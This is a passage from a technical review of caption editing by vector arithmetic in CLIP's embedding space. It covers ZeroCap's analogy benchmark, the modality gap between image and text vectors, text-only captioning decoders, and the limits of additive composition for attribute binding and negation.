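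But the benchmark doesn't include captions of the second picture without any edit, so we can't tell how much the arithmetic contributed. ZeroCap's ordinary captions already name famous people, cities and films, so a picture of Steve Jobs might produce "Apple" without the vectors for Bill Gates and Microsoft, and a picture of pizza might produce "Italy". Linzen's nearest-neighbour test provided this kind of baseline for word analogies. We don't know how much of the 0.3 such a baseline would explain here.

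Dividing recall by BLEU-1 gives a rough estimate of output length, since a text of n words with one right word has a BLEU-1 of 1/n. The estimate is about three words for buildings and about eleven for food, so many of the food answers must have contained the country within a longer phrase.

### Why ClipCap did so badly

*ClipCap* (Mokady, Hertz and Bermano, 2021) trains a small network to translate a CLIP image vector into a short series of vectors that GPT-2 takes as input in place of words. One version also retrains GPT-2 on the captions. A second version leaves GPT-2 unchanged and uses a more powerful translating network. The second version did slightly better on COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions.

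The ZeroCap paper lists captioning scores for ClipCap that exactly match those of the version with a retrained GPT-2, which suggests it used that version for comparison. That version had learned to write in the style of COCO captions, such as "a man is riding a motorbike on a dirt road", which seldom name a country or a company. It could have written about a plate of food even if it had perfectly identified "Italy" in the vector. The ClipCap version that left GPT-2 unchanged would have made a fairer comparison.

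ClipCap is also handicapped by how it uses the vector. Its translating network was trained only on embeddings of real photographs, and Japan minus sushi plus pizza is not one. ZeroCap only compares the target vector with texts, without passing it through a network, so it can use any vector, although CLIP's training doesn't guarantee that those comparisons mean much.

ClipCap's recall of 0.24 for leaders looks odd. Combined with its BLEU-1 of 0.008, it would mean outputs of about thirty words, whereas the scores for buildings and CEOs imply about twelve. Either the recall or the BLEU-1 may be a misprint. If the recall is correct, ZeroCap's advantage for leaders is only 0.04, or two or three questions if the 320 relations divide evenly among the five kinds.

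### Canberra minus Australia

The paper's error analysis is more informative than its scores. In some near misses, ZeroCap answered "Sydney" instead of "Canberra", "Canadian" instead of "Canada", and "Sinai" instead of "Egypt". Tewel and colleagues attribute the first error to the web mentioning Sydney more often. They also report that the system failed to form relations with a picture of Xi Jinping, which they attribute to training data that favours Western subjects. Other answers were just "flag" or "flickr image", the latter because many of CLIP's training pictures came from Flickr.

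The Canberra errors have a different cause. Tewel and colleagues suggest that CLIP associates Canberra with its university. Subtracting a picture of Australia from a picture of Canberra should have given a direction from a country to its capital, but adding that direction to China gave "Chinese university", adding it to Germany gave "German university", and adding it to the UK gave "Berkeley", which is in California.

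In two of these cases, the addition itself worked: the text correctly combined the country from the new picture with the concept from the direction, but the direction represented the wrong concept. A picture of Canberra differs from a picture of Australia in many ways, and being a capital is one of the least visible, so the decoder can't identify the difference the editor intended from a single pair of examples.

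Averaging over many pairs would probably have helped. In an average of London minus the UK, Paris minus France and thirty other such differences, the university would mostly cancel out and "capital" would remain. Zhao and colleagues had already averaged differences this way with their text autoencoder.

The benchmark's 320 results are also not independent, because Tewel and colleagues applied each direction to several pictures. They note that one wrong direction can therefore cause many errors. If each direction served ten questions, for example, the results would come from only 32 directions, and a few that happened to work well or badly could change the average a good deal.

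### Grading captions with CLIP

TheSLOT third score in the benchmark, the CLIP score, was between 0.64 and 0.70 for ZeroCap and between 0.18 and 0.26 for ClipCap. Tewel and colleagues describe ZeroCap's range as a correlation of about 70 percent, but the score is a cosine between two text embeddings, not a success rate. They don't report the score for a wrong country, which might be nearly as high, since "Image of France" and "Image of Italy" are similar texts.

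Evaluating ZeroCap with CLIP is also partly circular, because ZeroCap writes its text by maximising a CLIP similarity. The circularity is indirect in the benchmark, where the score compares the output with the correct answer and not with the target vector, but direct in ordinary captioning. On COCO, ZeroCap's CLIP score was 0.87, against 0.77 or 0.78 for three systems trained on human captions. On CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions that people wrote, it scored 14.6 against 108 to 141. Tewel and colleagues reasonably object that the trained systems had learned the annotators' style, which explains some of the CIDEr gap but doesn't make the CLIP score independent of what ZeroCap optimises.

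An experiment in the ZeroCap paper shows the effect of optimizing more strongly for the CLIP score. It compared ZeroCap with two simpler methods and had 40 people choose the best caption for each of 50 pictures. It also measured perplexity, which is lower when the text is more predictable to another language model.

| How the method picks each token | CLIP score | Perplexity | Share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
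| Highest CLIP score | 0.98 | 8.61 | 8.9% |
| Highest mix of CLIP and language model scores | 0.91 | 6.04 | 20.6% |
| ZeroCap's adjusted keys and values | 0.87 | 5.50 | 70.5% |

People ranked the methods in exactly the reverse order of their CLIP scores. The method with a near-perfect CLIP score of 0.98 captioned a cake as "A real food model cake at Carpoolcar at Includes on San On."

The same group later adapted ZeroCap to video in *Zero-Shot Video Captioning with Evolving Pseudo-Tokens* (Tewel, Shalev and colleagues, 2022) and compared it with VNS-GRU, a system trained on human captions. They scored both systems with CLIP and with BLIP, another model that matches images with text, so ZeroCap can be checked with a model other than CLIP.

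| Video collection | Judge | ZeroCap | VNS-GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSR-VTT | CLIP | 0.710 | 0.626 |
| MSR-VTT | BLIP | 0.575 | 0.623 |
| MSVD | CLIP | 0.765 | 0.673 |
| MSVD | BLIP | 0.642 | 0.646 |

ZeroCap has a clear lead when scored with CLIP, but when scored another way it loses on one collection and roughly ties on the other. So a good part of its advantage came from being scored with the same model that had guided it.

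Annotators rated ZeroCap's captions higher than ClipCap's on 50 pictures from the web. ZeroCap scored 3.98 out of 5 for fitting the picture and 3.79 for sounding human, while ClipCap scored 3.21 and 3.17. The pictures included video game screenshots and the like, which suit a system with wide knowledge better than one trained on COCO. These ratings, like the votes in the experiment above, were for unedited captions, and no one rated the captions produced by vector arithmetic.

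### Whether the rest of the caption survives

For caption editing, the largest omission is that Tewel and colleagues never measured whether the rest of a caption's content stays when one concept is changed. Their benchmark couldn't measure this because each correct answer is one word. When the answer for a picture of pizza is "Italy", mentioning the pizza doesn't help. The examples don't show this reliably either, because the paper prints plain captions for 200 randomly chosen pictures but no random sample of the arithmetic results.

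It would be hard to measure how well an edit preserves the rest of a ZeroCap caption, because even unedited captions contain details that the pictures don't support. ZeroCap described beach chairs as being in "the northern city of Wisconsin", and a parked motorcycle as "displayed in 2015". It called a figure in an abstract illustration of a terrorist "a Palestinian", which Tewel and colleagues list as an example of bias. If an edited caption mentions a city that isn't in the picture, the edit may not have caused the error. One would have to caption each picture several times without an edit, see how much the text varies, and count only the changes beyond that variation.

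Some of the made-up content in the captions comes from using GPT-2 as it is, since it learned from web pages and not from captions. Tewel and colleagues tried suppressing capitalised words to keep out the names of websites and photographers, but the captions became more generic and lost some real-world knowledge. Suppressing these words would also be a problem on the benchmark, where every answer is a capitalised name.

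Su, Lan and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Can See*, tried a different remedy, training GPT-2 on the text of COCO captions, without the pictures, before rerunning ZeroCap's plain captioning. ZeroCap's CIDEr was then 34.5, compared with 14.6 in the original paper. Their own method, MAGIC, reached 49.3 and ran almost 27 times as fast. It adds the CLIP score directly when choosing among GPT-2's candidates, with no gradient steps. This result seems to contradict the earlier experiment, in which people disliked captions chosen from combined scores, but MAGIC starts from a GPT-2 that already writes captions and also penalises repetition. Su and colleagues didn't test vector arithmetic with either system.

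ZeroCap also fixes each word before the rest of the sentence is written. CLIP therefore has to score fragments such as "Image of a bald", although it was trained on whole captions. In the video paper, Tewel and colleagues say that this makes it hard to keep the text fluent when it must fit several different frames. In each of 16 rounds, their replacement writes a whole sentence and then adjusts the input to GPT-2. On MSR-VTT, it lowered perplexity from 54.7 to 18.4. A sum of two pictures poses a similar problem, since one sentence has to fit both, but the video paper doesn't test sums or differences of vectors.

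### Two later tests

*Bridging Vision and Language Spaces with Assignment Prediction* (Park, Lee and Sohn, 2024) reused the original benchmark to test a trained system, VLAP. VLAP leaves CLIP and GPT-2 unchanged and trains a single linear layer between them on three million captioned images. The test left out the questions about leaders because pairs like Obama and the USA had gone out of date.

| Relation | ZeroCap recall | VLAP recall | ZeroCap BLEU-1 | VLAP BLEU-1 |
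|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building to country | 0.32 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Country to capital | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| CEO to company | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Food to country | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.17 |

The ZeroCap figures are identical to those from 2021, so Park and colleagues probably copied them instead of running ZeroCap again. Still, VLAP's results suggest that pictures hold more usable relations than ZeroCap expressed. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the decoder, because VLAP uses a set of CLIP vectors for different parts of the picture, whereas ZeroCap uses a single vector that summarises it.

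Park and colleagues also show edits to whole captions, which are closer to what an editor would want. VLAP captioned one picture "Two people riding bikes on a boardwalk with boats". Subtracting a picture of two people gave "A beautiful view of the water", and subtracting a view of the ocean gave "Two people riding bikes at sunset". Both new captions are fluent and omit what was subtracted. But the first also lost the bikes, the boardwalk and the boats. The second kept the people and their bikes but lost the boardwalk and added a sunset that the original caption didn't mention. These too are selected examples, and Park and colleagues don't measure how well the edits preserve the rest of the caption either.

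The other test did rerun ZeroCap, on new questions, and it performed very poorly. In *Multi-modal Reasoning with LLMs for Visual Semantic Arithmetic*, Xu, Ji and Chen (2026) collected over 1,500 pairs of things linked by 18 everyday relations, such as "used for" and "made of", and generated a picture of each thing. In one task, a system gets two pictures and must pick their relation from a list. In the other, it gets three pictures and must complete the analogy.

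| System | Relation, 4 options | Relation, 6 options | Analogy recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25% | 16.7% | – |
| ZeroCap, pictures | 20.8% | 18.7% | 0.006 |
| ZeroCap, words instead of pictures | 21.1% | 14.5% | 0.007 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, pictures | 31.5% | 26.0% | 0.074 |
| Xu and colleagues' trained model, pictures | 51.3% | 35.5% | 0.081 |

ZeroCap did no better than chance on the relations and completed about six analogies in a thousand. The last two systems in the table are vision-language models that receive the pictures and a written question, and don't use vector arithmetic.

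The questions may explain part of the failure. ZeroCap writes descriptions, so Xu and colleagues had to match each output to the relation with the closest CLIP embedding, and a caption wouldn't normally include "made of". The analogies don't need this conversion, but some of the expected answers are strange, such as "birth" for "author" minus "book" plus "child". Even the model that Xu and colleagues trained for the task got only 8 percent of the analogies right.

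ZeroCap did just as badly when Xu and colleagues replaced the pictures with words, so that every vector in the calculation was a text embedding. The modality gap between image and text embeddings therefore can't be the main reason for the poor results here, though Xu and colleagues blame both the gap and ZeroCap's instability.

A likelier reason for the drop from 0.3 to 0.006 is the kind of relation tested. The 2021 benchmark linked countries, capitals and companies to famous places, foods and people, and these associations appear often in the web data used to train CLIP and GPT-2. A baguette suggests France even without an added direction. A saddle and a horse are also related, but no single word stands out as the answer once the two pictures are reduced to a difference of vectors.

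## Why image and text vectors are not interchangeable, 2021 to 2025

The easiest way to get a vector for "dog" is to embed the word, but the vector being edited usually comes from a photograph. ZeroCap mixed the two kinds when it took the image vector for a picture of breakfast, added the text vector for "image of a night" and subtracted the one for "image of a day". Mixing them is risky because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions of the space.

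In *Mind the Gap*, Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured this separation, the modality gap, on 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions. The distance between the average image vector and the average text vector was 0.82, in a space where every vector has length 1. The average cosine between a photograph and its own caption therefore can't be above about 0.66, and it reaches that limit only if the same vector separates every pair. For comparison, two captions picked at random had an average cosine of 0.51.

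### Why training leaves a gap

CLIP's loss falls when a photograph is closer to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch, however far away all of them are. Suppose we shift every text vector by the same vector g, at right angles to all the differences between image vectors. Every dot product between an image and a text then changes by the same amount. The loss turns these dot products into probabilities in a way that ignores any amount added to all of them, so it doesn't change either. (Scaling the vectors back to length 1 complicates this.)

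*Connect, Collapse, Corrupt* (Zhang, Sui and Yeung-Levy, 2024) proves that training can't close a gap between image and text vectors along a direction in which neither kind of vector varies. The training signal for an image vector consists only of differences between text vectors, and vice versa, so it has no component in that direction.

CLIP's image and text vectors are separated even before training. Liang and colleagues found that an untrained network maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, a common type of image network, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99. CLIP's image and text encoders start with different random weights, so their vectors occupy different cones.

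Training can also create a gap where there was none. When Liang and colleagues moved the text vectors onto the image vectors before training, the gap grew from 0.04 to 0.75 during training. Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024) replaced the text encoder with a second image encoder in *It's Not a Modality Gap*. Each training pair was the same picture twice, and the two sets of vectors overlapped at the start. After training brought the loss to zero, the centres of the two sets were only 0.06 apart, yet a linear classifier could tell with 100 percent accuracy which encoder a vector came from. So a small distance between the centres doesn't mean the two sets have mixed.

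Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders identical starting weights and still got a gap, but only at low temperatures. The temperature is the number that divides the cosines before they become probabilities, and in CLIP it ends up at 0.01. By their account, the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes mismatched pairs apart, and two encoders that share no weights can separate the mismatched pairs by moving their whole sets of vectors away from each other. Liang and colleagues' results also depend on temperature. At 0.01, moving CLIP's image and text vectors closer together by hand increased the loss, whereas fine-tuning CLIP at 0.1 or 1 greatly reduced the gap or closed it.

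*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other proposed causes, including mismatched image-caption pairs, too little training and problems in the training data. The experiments with identical pictures show that a gap can form without any of these, though they may widen it. The same paper notes that narrowing the gap after training can make CLIP worse at other tasks. Mager and colleagues instead changed the loss so that it also compares images with images and texts with texts, which reduced the gap without hurting retrieval on COCO. Most captioning systems use CLIP as OpenAI released it, with the gap in place.

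### What a difference cancels

Zhang and colleagues model the vector x of a photograph and the vector y of its caption as

x − y = g + ε

where g is the same for every pair and ε is a random leftover that differs from pair to pair. If we ignore ε for now, we can work out which edits the gap spoils.

Let i_dog be the vector of a picture showing only a dog, and t_dog the vector of the word "dog". To edit a photograph, we would like to use i_dog, but we usually have only t_dog. With a constant offset, i_dog = t_dog + g, and the same holds for any other concept. Therefore

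i_cat − i_dog = (t_cat + g) − (t_dog + g) = t_cat − t_dog

Subtracting one text vector from another cancels the offset between text and image vectors, so the result equals the difference between the two corresponding image vectors. A single text vector still contains that offset.

| Edit with text vectors | The same edit in image vectors | Error |
|---|---|---|
| x + s·(t_cat − t_dog) | x + s·(i_cat − i_dog) | none |
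| x + s·t_night | x + s·i_night − s·g | −s·g |
| x − s·t_dog | x − s·i_dog + s·g | +s·g |

At strength 1, the error is 0.82 long, nearly as long as the photograph's own vector. An editor who only wants to remove the dog can avoid this error by first subtracting the average text vector from t_dog, as Tokas and colleagues do with their concept vectors. The edit is then a difference between two text vectors again.

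To measure how constant g is, Zhang and colleagues put COCO pairs into random groups of 100 and averaged x − y within each group. The averages had a length of 0.83, with a spread of 0.01, and the cosine between two groups' averages was 0.99. They were also nearly perpendicular to the differences between images. But averages over random groups would agree even if the offset for kitchens differed from the offset for streets, since every group would contain some of each. Grouping the pairs by subject would have been a better test.

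These figures also imply that ε is large. If the leftovers are independent, a cosine of 0.99 between averages of 100 pairs means that a single pair's leftover is roughly 0.6 to 1 in length, about as long as the gap. Subtraction doesn't cancel it, because the difference t_cat − t_dog contains the leftovers of both words, which together are about 1.4 times as long as one.

### SIMAT: adding "dog minus cat" to a photograph

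In *Embedding Arithmetic of Multimodal Queries for Image Retrieval*, Couairon, Douze and colleagues (2021) tested the kind of edit that cancels the offset. Their data set, SIMAT, has 5,989 pictures and 17,996 requested changes. Each picture has a subject, a relation and an object, such as "a man sitting on a chair", and each request replaces one of the three.

To change a cat into a dog, researchers added s·(t_dog − t_cat) to the picture's vector and retrieved the picture whose vector had the highest cosine similarity with the result. An edit succeeded if OSCAR, another model that matches pictures with text, gave the wanted description a probability above 50 percent for the retrieved picture. The score is the success rate, weighted so that common changes don't dominate. This retrieval test can show that an edited vector is close to the vectors of the right photographs, but not that a decoder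 would write the right caption from it.

| Method | SIMAT score |
|---|---|
| CLIP, strength 1 | 15.9 |
| CLIP, strength 3 | 35.4 |
| CLIP, picture replaced by its closest caption before the edit | 39.7 |
| CLIP fine-tuned on COCO, strength 1 | 48.2 |
| CLIP, search with the wanted description itself | 65.9 |

The search excluded the original picture, much as word analogy tests exclude the input words. Couairon and colleagues removed requests that the original picture already satisfied, but they don't report how often the nearest other picture would satisfy the request without any edit.

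The score is also a weak measure of whether the rest of the scene is preserved, because OSCAR checks the two parts of the description that should stay the same but nothing outside that description. This is why searching with the wanted description alone scores highest, even though it ignores the background of the original photograph.

A constant offset can't explain the low scores for ordinary CLIP. The edit uses a text difference, which cancels g, and the search compares the result only with other image vectors. The trouble must come from the leftovers, or from cats and dogs not differing in the same way from one picture to the next. The need for a strength of 3 fits this. Bhalla and colleagues' coefficients suggested that a full concept vector is already about twice too long, but they compared pictures with pictures. If only a third of a text difference lies along the direction in which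 the pictures differ, it has to be three times as long to have the same effect. (The edit may also need extra strength just to get past the original picture's close neighbours.)

For the fine-tuned version, Couairon and colleagues kept CLIP's encoders fixed and trained a linear layer on top of each. The best temperature for vector arithmetic was 0.1, and the best strength was then 1. A temperature of 0.01 worked better for ordinary matching of images and captions. Even in the fine-tuned space, the same text differences worked much better on captions than on images. When they edited a caption's vector and looked up the nearest caption, they got the right one 82.4 percent of the time.

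Fahim and colleagues report that CLIP got better at arithmetic with image and text vectors when they fine-tuned it with extra loss terms that reduce the gap between the two. If the arithmetic adds the difference between two text vectors, as in SIMAT, the gap cancels anyway, so the improvement probably came from another effect of the new terms, such as spreading the vectors more evenly over the space. *Geodesic Multi-Modal Mixup for Robust Fine-Tuning* (2022) uses SIMAT itself to compare fine-tuning methods, again by retrieving pictures.

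### Decoders that learn from text alone

The gap matters more when a decoder takes the vector as input. Several captioning systems train their decoder on text alone. They embed a caption with CLIP's text encoder and train the decoder to rebuild the caption from that vector. To caption a photograph, they give the decoder an image vector instead.

This works badly without a correction for the gap. In *DeCap* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), the CIDEr score on COCO was 25.7 without the correction and 91.2 with it. The corrections in CapDec, DeCap and TOMCap (December 2025) would each affect an edited vector differently. None of the three papers tests edits, so the effects described here are inferred from how the systems work.

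#### CapDec: adding noise

*Text-Only Training for Image Captioning using Noise-Injected CLIP* (Nukrai, Mokady and Globerson, 2022) describes CapDec, which adds Gaussian noise to each text vector during training. The decoder must produce the same caption from any nearby vector, ideally including the matching image's vector. Nukrai et al. chose the amount of noise by measuring how much the five captions of each picture differed, using only 15 COCO pictures. CapDec scored 91.8 CIDEr on COCO, against 113.1 for ClipCap, which trains on image-caption pairs.

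Noise didn't help the decoder rebuild captions from text vectors or improve ClipCap, so its benefit seems specific to switching from text vectors to image vectors. Nukrai and colleagues also tried shifting image vectors by the difference between the average image vector and the average text vector. This beat CapDec when CapDec used little noise, but not when it used the best amount. Zhang and colleagues later tested both noise and shifting with the same decoder.

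| Correction | CIDEr on COCO |
|---|---|
| None | 13.0 |
| Subtract each kind's average | 25.2 |
| Noise | 87.6 |
| Both | 93.3 |

Subtracting the averages removes the constant offset but recovers only a small part of the lost quality. This agrees with the estimate that the differences left after subtraction are as long as the gap. Zhang and colleagues argue that noise makes the decoder insensitive to small changes in its input rather than closing the gap.

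That insensitivity should also affect small edits. CapDec's noise has a variance of 0.016 for each number in the vector, so it typically moves the vector by about 0.13 along any one direction, including the "dog" direction. If the vectors have length 1, an edit with a strength of 0.1 is smaller than the shifts the decoder learned to ignore, and it will probably leave the caption unchanged. A strength of 0.5 is about four times the typical shift and should have a visible effect. Fine distinctions will be affected most, because two captions with a cosine similarity of 0.97 have vectors 0.25 apart, and noise of this size will often make one look like the other.

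The noise may also make single text vectors safer to use. Captions hardly vary along the gap direction, so the variation there during training is mostly noise, and the decoder may learn to ignore it, along with the error s·g.

#### DeCap: mixing stored captions

DeCap trains its decoder without noise and changes the image vector instead. It stores the text vectors of its training captions, about 560,000 for COCO, and replaces the image vector v with a weighted average of them. The weight of a stored caption with vector m is

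w ∝ exp(100 · (m · v))

The method then scales the average to length 1 and decodes it. Decoding the average gave a CIDEr of 91.2, whereas decoding only the closest caption's vector gave 62.9. A random 1 percent of the stored captions worked nearly as well as all of them.

If we subtract s·d from the image vector, each caption's weight is multiplied by exp(−100 · s · (m · d)). The edit therefore changes how much each stored caption counts, but the result is always a mixture of the same captions. Suppose there are only two, with these invented similarities:

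| Stored caption | Similarity to the image | Similarity to the "dog" direction | Share at strength 0 | Share at 0.1 | Share at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a dog on a beach" | 0.30 | 0.50 | 95% | 50% | 5% |
| "people on a beach" | 0.27 | 0.20 | 5% | 50% | 95% |

A strength of 0.2 removes the dog but adds people who aren't in the photograph. With half a million captions, the mixture would usually contain better options, but it would still be pulled towards scenes that people often describe, and captions describe beaches with people more often than empty ones.

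The offset error from a single text vector leaves DeCap's weights unchanged if g is at right angles to all differences between captions, because the error then adds the same amount to every similarity. But Zhang and colleagues measured cosines between the gap and differences between images and found a spread of 0.06, and DeCap multiplies similarities by 100. If captions behave like images here, an error of length 0.82 could change the ratio between two captions' weights by a factor of more than 100.

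#### TOMCap: retrieving captions

TOMCap, the system in *Text-Only Training for Image Captioning with Retrieval Augmentation and Modality Gap Correction* by Fonseca, Martins and Rocha (2025), uses a newer relative of CLIP called SigLIP2. It moves text vectors into the image region by adjusting each number separately:

t′ = (t − text average) · (image spread / text spread) + image average

The averages and standard deviations come from unrelated sets of pictures and captions, so the method doesn't require matched pairs. TOMCap also adds noise, then retrieves the four stored captions closest to the vector and puts them in GPT-2's prompt. GPT-2 also receives the vector through extra attention layers.

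Correcting the averages raised CIDEr on COCO from 79.3 to 102.2, and correcting the spreads as well raised it to 103.4. Fonseca and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to better retrieval. The averages cancel in t′_cat − t′_dog, but the ratio of spreads doesn't, so a text difference needs to be scaled by that ratio before it is added to an image vector.

Retrieval probably matters more for edits than this correction does. TOMCap scored 101.6 with only the retrieved captions and 76.6 with only the vector. An edit would therefore act mainly by changing which four captions the system retrieves, and a small edit may not change any of them. TOMCap also trains GPT-2 to write the closest stored caption rather than the original one, which favours general descriptions over unusual details. If the retrieved captions still mention a dog after the edit, GPT-2 will probably mention it too.

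## Which concepts add up in CLIP's space, and which do not, 2023 to 2026

Correcting for the modality gap moves a text vector into the right region of CLIP's space, but caption arithmetic also requires a scene's vector to be roughly the sum of the vectors of its parts. Between 2023 and 2026, several groups tested this in CLIP and similar encoders by measuring similarity, classification and retrieval. None of them decoded an edited vector into a caption, so their results are only indirect evidence about caption editing.

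### When a phrase is the sum of its parts

In the additive model of Trager and colleagues, the vector of a phrase such as "a red bike" is

u(red, bike) = u₀ + u_red + u_bike

Here the context vector u₀ is the average of all the phrase vectors in the set, and the vector for each part is the average for the phrases that contain it, minus u₀. Trager and colleagues prove that these averages give the closest additive approximation in squared distance, even when the phrase vectors don't add up exactly. The colour vectors sum to zero, so u_red represents red relative to the other colours in the set, and would change if the set did.

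Exact addition is a strong requirement. Pairing 115 adjectives with 245 objects gives 28,175 phrases. If every phrase's vector is exactly the sum of a context vector, an adjective vector and an object vector, all the phrase vectors fit in 359 dimensions (one for the context, 114 for the adjectives and 244 for the objects).

CLIP's training gives some reason to expect this structure. It turns dot products into probabilities using an exponential, and the exponential of a sum is a product, so adding vectors corresponds to multiplying probabilities. Trager and colleagues prove that the phrase vectors add up exactly if and only if the model treats colour and object as independent for every image, meaning that for a given image, the probability of each colour is the same whichever object the phrase names. This is reasonable for a picture of one bike but wrong for a picture of a red cube and a blue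 sphere, where the colour depends on the object.

Trager and colleagues used the labels of two image collections to test how well real phrases fit. MIT-States combines the 115 adjectives and 245 objects above, and UT Zappos combines 16 properties with 12 types of shoe.

| Average distance from a phrase's vector to | MIT-States | UT Zappos |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of its context, attribute and object parts | 0.23 | 0.16 |
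| The average of the vectors for its two separate words | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| The vector of another phrase | 0.78 | 0.58 |

The computed parts fit much better than the vectors of the actual words, so an editor who just embeds "red" starts with the wrong vector. The sums explain about 41 percent of the variation among the MIT-States phrases if the reported figures are squared distances, and about 82 percent if they are all plain distances. Trager and colleagues describe them as squared distances, but one of their other figures is too large to be one, so it is unclear which percentage is right.

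Some of this structure comes from shared words rather than from meaning. Even when the text encoder was untrained, with random weights, a sum approximated the phrase vectors fairly well, because two phrases that contain "red" share part of their input. Pairs of countries and capitals are better evidence that the structure reflects meaning, since their names have no words in common. When Trager and colleagues plotted these vectors, the regular pattern appeared only with the trained encoder.

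Sums fit less well when words change each other's meaning, as in "cold shoulder" or "big apple". When Trager and colleagues gave the phrase "green house" to Stable Diffusion, an image generator that takes its instructions from a CLIP text encoder, "house" influenced what "green" meant. They got houses that were green in colour by averaging "green" over several objects and adding the result to "house". When they instead computed "green" from "house" alone, the pictures looked more like greenhouses as they increased its strength. Adding a place also worked for "on the beach" and "on a street", but failed for "underwater" and "in a volcano".

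The sums were useful for classification too. On MIT-States, the 28,175 original phrase vectors correctly identified both the adjective and the object for 7.7 percent of pictures. The sums, which need only 360 stored vectors, did so for 11.5 percent. On UT Zappos, the sums did slightly worse than the original phrase vectors, at 10.8 percent compared with 12.4 percent.

The closest test to editing a scene was a search for photographs of particular garments. A query might be "a person wearing my shirt sitting on a couch", with five photographs to show which shirt. Trager and colleagues replaced "my shirt" with "a shirt" and embedded the sentence, then added the average vector of the five photographs minus the average vector of all shirt photographs. On a scale where 100 means the right picture always came first, the sentence alone scored 17.6, a version that didn't subtract the average shirt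 scored 22.1, and the full edit scored 37.0. As the modality gap would suggest, adding a difference between image vectors to a text vector helped much more than adding an image vector on its own.

### Red cubes and blue spheres

If phrases really are sums, the colours in a scene come loose from their objects:

(red cube) + (blue sphere) = 2u₀ + red + blue + cube + sphere = (blue cube) + (red sphere)

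So for any picture, the scores of "red cube" and "blue sphere" add up to the same total as the scores of "blue cube" and "red sphere". CLIP therefore can't rank both true phrases above both false ones, however good its image encoder is.

The same algebra limits editing. The two scenes have the same vector, so the edit that should swap their colours is the zero vector, which changes nothing. If an editor starts with a red cube and a red sphere and wants only the cube to be blue, subtracting one "red" and adding one "blue" gives one red and one blue object, but nothing in the vector assigns the blue to the cube.

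Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, make a similar argument about images. They ask where a perfect encoder would put each picture:

1. A picture of a cube and a sphere should be as similar as possible to "cube" and "sphere" and as dissimilar as possible to every other object. If the object vectors are spread evenly enough to sum to about zero, the best place is the sum of the cube and sphere vectors, scaled to length 1.
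2. A red cube should be more similar to a blue cube than to a sphere. The colour can therefore only be a small shift away from "cube", mostly towards the text vector for "red".
3. If red is equally typical of cubes and spheres, the shift is the same for both.
4. Adding up the two coloured objects then gives the same vector whichever object has which colour.

Kang and colleagues conclude that no space like CLIP's can represent both the contents of a scene and which attribute belongs to which object. Their argument doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Their requirements are inequalities, and one is only that the two scenes have different vectors. Adding a small component at right angles to all the object and colour vectors could record the pairing and still satisfy the requirements for contents and binding. The sum in step 1 is the best position under one particular scoring rule, but the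 requirements allow other positions. When Kang and colleagues added random noise to the simulated vectors, the cosine between the two scenes was close to 1, which doesn't mean their vectors were identical.

The argument is more convincing as an account of what CLIP tends to do. On CLEVR-bind, a test of matching attributes to objects, two versions of CLIP scored 22.2 and 20.2 percent, below the 25 percent expected from guessing.

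Step 1 also affects the right steering strength. If a picture contains n objects whose vectors are at right angles, scaling the sum to length 1 leaves 1/√n of each. The right amount to subtract would be 0.71 with two objects, 0.5 with four and 0.33 with nine, so a strength that cleanly removes a dog from an empty beach would be too high for a crowded one. The supplement to *Is CLIP ideal?* reports a similar trend in COCO photographs, where the similarity between a picture and the names of its objects fell as the number of objects rose. Beyond six to eight objects, it was no higher than the similarity between those names and pictures of random noise.

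### Left, right and not

Kang and colleagues treat position much like colour, as a small addition to the vector for "a cube and a sphere". They place "cube left of sphere" and "cube right of sphere" as far apart as possible, which makes the two additions exact opposites. They then consider a picture that should resemble two others, because it shares an object's location in the frame with one and the relation between the objects with the other. But in their small world those two pictures differ in every aspect of position, so their additions are also opposites, and no vector can point towards both.

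This result depends on making opposites point in opposite directions. If "left" and "right" were at right angles instead, one picture could resemble both of the others. The example of "beside" is more relevant to caption arithmetic. It covers both left and right, so its natural place is halfway between them, where the two additions cancel and leave "a cube and a sphere" with no position. In practice, CLIP scored 31.9 and 30.5 percent on WhatsUp, a test of spatial relations where guessing would score 25 percent.

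Negation fails in CLIP's image search. In *Negation Matters*, Pokhrel and Sheshappanavar (2026) searched for "An image of a dog not on a beach", and all of CLIP's top five pictures showed a beach or sand.

In the model that Kang and colleagues use, the best vector for "not a chair" is the negative of the chair vector, because it must be far from chairs and close to everything else. But two minus signs cancel:

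(−chair) · (−penguin) = chair · penguin

"Not a chair" and "not a penguin" are then exactly as dissimilar as "chair" and "penguin", although many pictures fit both negative descriptions. "Not a chair" is even closer to "penguin" than to "not a penguin".

Negating a concept in a caption is different from removing it. "A beach without a dog" states that the dog is absent, while "a beach" doesn't mention dogs. Someone who subtracts "dog" from a photograph's vector normally wants the second caption. Subtraction could still produce it even if CLIP fails to represent "without a dog", but subtracting too much moves the vector into the region where Kang and colleagues' argument applies.

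### What a decoder could still recover

A decoder may be able to write different captions for two scenes whose vectors are very similar, but not for two whose vectors are identical. CLIP's score is a single cosine, which a small component of the vector barely changes, whereas a decoder can learn to give that component a large effect. SONAR, for example, gave a sentence and its negation nearly the same vector, although its decoder had learned to rebuild sentences from such vectors.

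In Kang and colleagues' attempted repair, position was much easier to recover from the image patches than from the single image vector. They compared every text token with every image patch, then trained a small network on the resulting grid of cosines. After training on synthetic pictures, it scored 62.6 percent on WhatsUp. A network trained on the same pictures with only the single image and text vectors scored 25.4 percent, which is chance. The training set was small, however, and a larger one might have allowed the second network to recover more from the single vectors.

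In *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, Li, Koh and Du (2025) found that vision-language models that generate text do significantly better than CLIP on such tasks with the same vision encoder, and concluded that the encoder often captures the necessary information but CLIP fails to extract it. The generative models usually take one vector per image patch, so their success doesn't show that ClipCap or CapDec could do the same from a single vector.

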